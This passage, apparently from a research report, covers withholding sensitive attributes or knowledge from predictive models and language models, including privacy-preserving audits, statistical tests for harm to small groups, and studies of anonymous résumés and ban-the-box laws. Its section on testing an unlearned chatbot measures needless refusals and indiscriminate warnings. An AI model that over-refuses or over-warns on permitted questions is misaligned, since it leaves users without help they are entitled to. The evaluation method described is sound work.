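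People can also object to being classified at all. Corpus and Koenecke regarded Google's guesses about gender as a harm for this reason, and guessing race from a surname raises the same problem. People of mixed descent may object to every box on a form. Patients often conceal mental disorders or sexually transmitted diseases, and some would avoid a doctor who insisted on recording them. If the people most afraid of discrimination are the most likely to refuse to answer, an audit will miss many cases of discrimination.

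These risks might be worth taking to uncover discrimination, but only if someone acts on the findings. If a measured disparity has no legal consequence, people face the danger of being on a list and may not benefit from it. The 2026 change in American lending rules therefore weakens both the argument for collecting data and the incentive to collect it.

How much danger a record adds depends on the attribute. Anyone with a list of names and addresses can already estimate race, so refusing to record it hides less than it seems to, although an estimate for one person is far less certain than a record. Sexual orientation, religion and immigration status are often much harder to guess, so a leaked list could expose people whom nobody would otherwise have found. The case for leaving these attributes out is therefore stronger.

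### Auditing without holding the data

A lender could check whether its model treats customers of different races fairly by surveying a sample about their race, instead of recording it for everyone. With 1,000 people from each group, an auditor would measure a 20-percentage-point gap in rejection rates to within about 3.4 points either way, and could destroy the answers afterwards. A survey exposes far fewer people, but it is less useful for small groups, and customers who answer may differ from those who don't.

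Another option is third-party custody, in which applicants give their race to a separate body, such as a statistics office. The lender sends that body its decisions, labelled with codes instead of names, and gets back only totals for each group, so its staff never see anyone's race. But the custodian's database can still leak, and a court or government can demand the data. The EU's condition on access by other parties might also rule this out for special categories of data.

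Secure computation avoids giving any one party custody of the sensitive data. The applicant's device records group membership as a 1 or a 0, then splits that value into two random-looking numbers, one for the lender and one for an auditor. In this small example, the last two digits of their sum give the true value.

| Rejected applicant | True value | Lender's number | Auditor's number |
|---|---|---|---|
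| First | 1 | 37 | 64 |
| Second | 0 | 82 | 18 |
| Third | 1 | 5 | 96 |
| Total (last two digits) | 2 | 24 | 78 |

Neither column by itself reveals anything about an applicant. The lender and the auditor each publish only their own total. These totals, 24 and 78, add up to 102, and the last two digits, 02, show that two of the three rejected applicants belong to the group. More elaborate versions can calculate error rates or train a model, but they need much more computing.

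The method fails if the lender and the auditor secretly combine their columns, and it can't correct a false answer from an applicant. It also makes problems harder to diagnose, because if the audit reveals a gap, nobody can open the affected applicants' files to find out what went wrong.

Even accurate totals can reveal private information about individuals. If the lender requests the total for all rejected applicants, and then for all but one, the difference reveals that applicant's group. The auditor can refuse such requests or add noise to each answer, but noise would make audits least reliable for the smallest groups, as in the example of the hospital with 100 patients.

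## How to test whether withholding does harm

An audit can show that a lender rejects one group more often than another, but not whether this is because the lender's model never received applicants' race. Finding out requires comparing the model with a version that did receive it. The same comparison works for a chatbot that has lost dangerous knowledge, but it takes more effort to set up.

### Comparing paired models

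A tester can proceed in this order:

1. Name the people whom the developer wants to protect and the decision that affects them. "Fairness to women" is too vague to test, but anyone can count how many women a court detains before trial.
2. Build two models that differ only in what the developer withholds. They need the same training method, the same amount of tuning and otherwise the same data. Comparing PREVENT with the older heart equations couldn't isolate the effect of race, because so much else had changed.
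3. Add a control model that loses an equal amount of unrelated data.
4. Measure each model's calibration within each group, find the decisions on which the models differ, and estimate what those differences are worth to each group.
5. Decide how large a loss to any group is acceptable before seeing any results.

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the data, so two models can differ even if the developer withholds nothing from either. Training several copies of each version shows how large these accidental differences are.

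The control separates the effect of losing particular content from the effect of having less text to learn from. Suppose a chatbot trained on everything gives a correct warning in 90 percent of emergencies. The figure falls to 82 percent for a version trained without texts on toxic chemicals, and to 88 percent for a control with the same amount of text on medieval history removed instead. Of the eight-point loss, two points come from having less text and six from the missing chemistry. Users suffer the whole eight points, so that is the figure to compare with the acceptable loss. The developer might recover two points by adding text on any subject, but would need safety information about chemicals to recover the other six.

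### What the changed decisions are worth

Switching models can only help or harm people for whom the two models give different decisions, so the tester can concentrate on those cases. Suppose a hospital can phone 1,000 of its 10,000 discharged patients. It tests two models for choosing whom to call, one that uses ethnicity and one blind to it. As in the earlier example of a 25 percent threshold, a call to a patient who would otherwise return to hospital does three units of good, and a needless call does one unit of harm. The models give the same decision for 9,820 patients. The table shows what happens to the other 180 if the hospital switches to the blind model.

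| | Patients | Lose a call | Of these, needed it | Gain a call | Of these, needed it | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 1,000 | 70 | 28 | 10 | 2 | −44 |
| Majority | 9,000 | 20 | 7 | 80 | 24 | +8 |

The 70 lost calls would have been worth 28 × 3 − 42 × 1 = 42 units, and the ten new calls lose another two, so minority patients lose 44 units per 1,000. Across all patients the loss is 36 units per 10,000, which a manager might dismiss as negligible. If the hospital had ruled out any loss above ten units per 1,000 in any group, the blind model would fail the test. A tester who set the limit afterwards could apply it only to the overall figure, and the model would pass.

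The tester has to know what would have happened to each patient without a call. A call may prevent a return to hospital, so the records should come from a year before the hospital began making calls. Lenders have a harder problem, since nobody knows whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

A simpler test would compare how often each group is screened, but equal rates can hide harm. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, illustrate this with lung cancer scans, which are worth having if a person's risk is above about 2 percent. In their data, 74 percent of Black people, 62 percent of white people, 36 percent of Hispanic people and 35 percent of Asian people were above that threshold. Screening 62 percent of every group would pass the test, but it would mean scanning Asian and Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.2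 percent, for whom a scan isn't worth having, and turning away Black people with a risk between 2 and 2.6 percent, who would benefit.

### A test for a language model

Suppose a developer has removed knowledge of toxic chemicals from a chatbot to prevent deliberate and accidental poisonings. The removal is meant to protect possible victims of a poisoner and anyone who comes across such chemicals at home. The relevant decision is what a user does after reading the chatbot's answer.

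The tester needs the original model, the altered model, and a control from which the developer has removed an unrelated subject by the same method. Making these versions takes fairly little compute with unlearning. With filtering, each version needs its own training run, so the tester may have to use small models and accept that a full-sized one could behave differently.

The test covers four abilities. The examples all concern two cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when mixed.

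| Ability | Test case | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising danger | A user who is cleaning with both products feels dizzy and asks how to remove a stain | Brings up the fumes although the user didn't ask |
| Giving a useful warning | A user has mixed the products and asks what to do | Tells the user to get to fresh air and call for help, with no serious errors |
| Refusing correctly | A user asks how to fill someone's room with the gas | Declines |
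| Avoiding needless refusals | A user asks which products to store apart | Answers |

Every dangerous case needs a harmless counterpart, such as a user who feels dizzy after standing up too quickly. Suppose the original model warns about poisoning in 90 percent of the dangerous cases and 10 percent of the harmless ones, while the altered model warns in 92 percent and 70 percent. On the dangerous cases alone, the altered model looks slightly better, but its warnings now do little to distinguish dangerous cases from harmless ones. DiffAware and CtxtAware form a pair for the same reason.

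Poison specialists should grade the answers without knowing which model produced them. An AI judge can grade more answers, but the specialists should check a sample of its grades. It helps to count confident false reassurance separately from refusals and gibberish, which are less likely to mislead a user.

The tester should also add questions generated for the altered model, using a search like the one Ko and colleagues ran to find knowledge holes. A long enough search will find failures in any model, so the tester should run the same search, with the same number of attempts, on the original and the control, and compare how many valid failures it finds in each model. The tester should keep these results separate from those of the prepared test cases.

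The tester should run the same cases on the finished product, which may do better or worse than the model alone. A web search could supply the missing warning, or a safety filter could block the user's question because it names a poison. The tester must also measure how much the altered model still helps a poisoner, in order to weigh the benefit of withholding against the harm.

### How many cases the test needs

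Suppose the original model gives a correct warning in 90 percent of cases and the tester wants to be able to detect a fall to 85 percent. Two conventions determine the number of cases. With a significance level of 5 percent, the test has a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference when none exists. With 80 percent power, it has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall of the chosen size. The number of cases for each model is then

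n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that correspond to the significance level and the power. Here the sum in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275, and the formula gives about 680 cases per model. Halving the fall that the test should detect roughly quadruples the number of cases.

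| Fall in correct warnings | Cases per model |
|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 |
| 90% to 88% | 3,800 |
| 90% to 89% | 14,700 |

The formula assumes that each model gets its own set of cases. If both models answer the same questions, only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. Suppose only the original model is right on 7 percent of the questions, and only the altered model is right on 2 percent. About 280 questions would then be enough to detect the five-point fall, provided they describe different situations. If they are 20 emergencies reworded 14 times each, the tester learns little more than 20 questions would show.

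Finding no significant difference between the models does not show that they are equally safe. With 200 separate cases for each model, success rates of 90 and 87 percent would not differ significantly. The 95 percent confidence interval for the loss would run from a gain of about three points to a loss of about nine. If the developer had set the acceptable loss at five points, the true loss could still be above or below that limit. Withholding should pass the test only if the whole interval lies below a five-point loss.

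### Why small groups go untested

If a group makes up 3 percent of a random sample, a test with 680 cases contains about 20 from that group. Collecting 680 cases from the group would take a random sample of almost 23,000. With 50 cases per model, the test would have only about a 12 percent chance of detecting a fall from 90 to 85 percent in the share of the group's emergencies that get a proper warning. It could reliably detect only a fall to about 68 percent or lower.

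Testing many groups further increases the number of cases needed in each. With ten groups and a 5 percent significance level for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40 percent even if withholding harms nobody. A common correction divides the significance level by the number of groups, which raises the required number of cases per group from 680 to about 1,160.

Testers can avoid much of this cost by collecting as many cases from small groups as from large ones. To calculate an overall figure, they then weight each group's results by its share of the population. Hospitals can also pool their records, or a developer can combine results from several years. If a group is still too small, publishing the confidence interval for its results at least shows readers how large a harm the test could have missed.

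Some groups go untested for reasons unrelated to sample size. American lenders generally have no record of their customers' race. In other cases, researchers have the data but publish only the overall result. Coots and colleagues' review describes a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. The original version gave systematically lower chances to Black and Hispanic women than to white women. Its developers replaced it with a version that doesn't use race. They reported that overall accuracy was similar, but didn't report the accuracy or the resulting recommendations for each group. The lending and cancer studies described earlier show that overall results can obscure large differences between groups.

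### When a person acts on the prediction

Judges, doctors and recruiters usually see a model's prediction and then make the decision themselves. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, show that a blind model can then lead to a wider gap between groups than an aware one, even though the blind model's predictions contain no gap.

Suppose a manager has to estimate how applicants with the same education would score on a test. The manager believes that men score ten points higher than women, but the true gap is two points. A blind model gives the manager one average for everybody with that education. This can correct the manager's idea of how well such people do in general, but it contains no information about the gap. The manager therefore goes on rating men ten points above women. An aware model gives a separate average for each gender,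 and the manager's estimates move towards the true gap:

final gap = (σ²·δ + m·τ²·Δ) / (σ² + m·τ²)

δ is the gap the manager believes in, Δ is the true gap, and m is the number of people of each gender used to calculate the averages. σ² measures how much individual scores vary, and τ² measures how unsure the manager is about each gender's average. If σ is 20 and τ is 10, averages based on four people of each gender reduce the manager's believed gap from 10 points to 6, and averages based on 36 reduce it to 2.8.

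| Gap between men and women | Model decides alone | Manager decides, using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 0 points | 10 points |
| Aware model, 36 people of each gender | 2 points | 2.8 points |

A test needs to compare the final decisions, because the models alone would suggest that blindness removes the gap. Gillis and colleagues prove more generally that the aware model leads to a smaller gap in decisions when there is enough data and the decision-maker exaggerates a real difference (or imagines one) but is willing to learn from the predictions. If the difference is real and the sample is large, the aware model also makes the final decisions more accurate. The proof doesn't cover a manager who simply prefers men or who can't be persuaded by any evidence. If the manager had underestimated the true gap, the formula implies that separate averages would widen the gap in decisions.

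Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a short maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, along with the average score of other test-takers, and earned more for accurate guesses. In three of the six versions of the experiment, the researchers calculated the averages separately for women and men, and in the other three they combined the genders. They had registered their hypothesis and a target of 1,250 participants in November 2022, so they could not choose a favourable measure or stopping point afterwards.

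Women had done better on the test than men. Participants who saw the combined averages still guessed, on average, that men had done better. Among those who saw separate averages, guesses for women and men did not detectably differ.

This supports the prediction that blind advice can disadvantage women, but the mechanism differed from the theory's. The researchers had shown participants equal numbers of women and men at each level of education, then weighted the guesses to match the real test-takers, among whom fewer women had degrees. Without the weights, participants who saw combined averages rated women and men about equally. They misjudged how education relates to scores for each gender, but did not mark women down directly. In the unweighted results, separate averages made the guesses more accurate but widened the gap between women and men, in women's favour. Testers therefore have to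 decide beforehand whether to measure harm by accuracy or by the size of the gap, because the two measures give different results here.

The 2023 version of the paper calls these results preliminary. In a June 2025 talk summary, Gillis still says the experiment confirms that leaving out protected characteristics can have unintended consequences. The guesses had no effect on the test-takers, so studies of real employers are a useful complement. Those employers had no predictive model, but the researchers' method of measuring the effects of withholding would work equally well for one.

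### Anonymous résumés in France

In 2006 France passed a law requiring firms with more than 50 employees to use anonymous résumés, but the government never issued the regulations to enforce it. The public employment service tested a voluntary scheme in 2009 and 2010. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) reports a randomised experiment that used this scheme.

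According to J-PAL's summary, *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France*, the employment service invited firms to take part if they had asked it to preselect applicants, and 1,005 firms (62 percent) agreed. After an agent had chosen suitable applicants for a job, the researchers decided at random whether the employer would get anonymous or ordinary résumés. The anonymous ones omitted the applicant's name, address, gender, nationality, photograph, age, marital status and number of children. The researchers followed 1,268 applicants and counted as a minority candidate anyone who was born abroad, had immigrant parents or lived in a deprived neighbourhood.

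Minority candidates' interview rate was 2.4 percentage points below other candidates' when résumés were ordinary and 13 points below when they were anonymous. The gap in hiring also widened, by 3.7 points. Employers held about as many interviews and made as many job offers as before, so minority candidates had lost places to others.

Because chance decided which jobs got anonymous résumés, this is strong evidence that anonymity caused the harm in these firms. The likely reason is that the firms were unusual. According to J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes*, those that joined and received ordinary résumés were twice as likely to interview minority candidates, and anonymity prevented them from favouring these candidates. Employers who knew that an applicant belonged to a minority also seem to have been more forgiving of gaps in employment, which were more common among minority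 applicants. Without the name and address, employers counted a gap fully against the applicant. Withholding one fact changed how employers interpreted another, as happens when a risk model can't account for heavy policing that has inflated an arrest record.

The government dropped the policy in 2015, partly because of these results. The experiment doesn't show what effect a compulsory scheme would have had, because the firms most likely to discriminate may have been among the 38 percent that declined to take part. A developer who tests a blind hiring tool only on enthusiastic early customers has the same problem.

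Where employers do discriminate, hiding identity can help. An often-cited study by Goldin and Rouse found that orchestras chose more women when musicians auditioned behind a screen. *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply* (Boring, Coffman and colleagues, 2026) also found benefits in a simulated job market. Online participants acting as recruiters assessed candidates for a coding task, using résumés that either showed or hid gender and age. When the résumés showed gender, recruiters were less likely to hire a woman than a man with the same qualifications.

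Boring and colleagues also let candidates choose whether to apply, which the French study did not test. Women applied more often when the résumés were blind, while men applied equally often either way. The people hired were no less skilled on average, and women made up at least as large a share of them. But the researchers then told every candidate, truthfully, that a recruiter would have rejected them. Women rejected on a blind résumé became less willing to apply again than women rejected on an ordinary one, probably because they couldn't attribute the rejection to discrimination. A test that ended after one round of applications would have overstated the benefit.

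### Bans on asking about criminal records

Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, named after the box that job applicants check if they have a criminal conviction. The laws usually make employers wait until later in the hiring process to ask about convictions or run a background check. They are mainly meant to help people with records, but supporters also hope to reduce unemployment among Black men, who are more likely to have a record. Because these aims protect different groups, a test has to measure the effect on each.

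Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 fictitious applications for low-wage jobs in New Jersey and New York City before and after bans took effect there in 2015. They sent each store applications from a pair of young men, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively white name, and randomly assigned whether each man had a felony conviction. Among employers who asked about records, a conviction lowered the callback rate from 13.4 percent to 8.2 percent.

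J-PAL's *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box* gives the callback rates at companies that removed the question.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 11.5% | 10.7% | 0.8 points |
| After the ban | 14.8% | 10.4% | 4.4 points |

Agan and Starr's explanation is that employers who could no longer see records guessed them from race, and exaggerated the real difference in conviction rates between Black and white men. White men with records gained a lot of callbacks, Black men with records gained fewer, and Black men without records lost callbacks because they could no longer show that their record was clean.

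The average callback rate for Black applicants hardly changed, so most of the wider gap came from white applicants' gains. If employers were calling back more people overall by the second round, Black applicants missed out on an improvement they would otherwise have shared. That possible loss would be hard to see without the white applicants' results, which is a good reason to include a comparison group in any before-and-after test. The averages also depend on the share of applicants with a conviction, which the researchers set.

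Fictitious applicants can't take a job, so the experiment doesn't show how the bans affected employment. Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, looked for this effect in the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey, from 2004 to 2014. They compared the change in employment after each ban with the change in places that had no ban at the time. Among Black men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, the bans lowered employment by 3.4 percentage points, or 5.1 percent. For Hispanic men of the same age and education, the estimated fall was 2.3 points, though the evidence was weaker.

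Later studies cast doubt on these figures. In *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, Burton and Wasser (2025) corrected mistakes in the record of which laws applied where. The estimate from the Current Population Survey stayed about the same. But in the American Community Survey, where Doleac and Hansen had found a smaller effect in the same direction, Burton and Wasser detected none. That survey is much larger and better able to detect a fall of this size, so a lack of cases can't explain the missing effect. The two surveys' results also differ by more than would be expected by chance.

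Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the Current Population Survey data to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They estimated that the laws were associated with a fall of three to four points in young Black men's employment up to 2014, a rise of two points afterwards, and no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. So few people hold those jobs that Kaestner and Wang consider an effect of that size implausible and suspect it is spurious. A tighter labour market after 2014 could also explain the change, because employers with few applicants are less able to reject whole groups.

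The evidence on people with criminal records is more favourable to the bans, at least in government hiring. CCRC's *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* describes a study that found bans in public employment helped people with records get jobs, with no sign that employers relied on racial stereotypes instead. The study's author called the evidence mixed when private employers are included.

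There is good evidence that the bans widened the racial gap in callbacks at the chain stores and restaurants that Agan and Starr tested, but only weak evidence that the bans reduced Black men's employment. The bans could have widened the callback gap without reducing employment if applicants found work elsewhere.

Employers may also have ignored the laws. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey from the Minneapolis–St Paul area in which 21 percent of businesses still asked about criminal records on their application forms in 2016, despite a ban. An employer can also look up an applicant's record early without telling anyone. If the information still reaches the people who make the decision, a finding of no effect is weak evidence about what withholding it would do. A tester should first check that the information is gone, by inspecting application forms or by trying to recover the removed facts from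 a model after unlearning.
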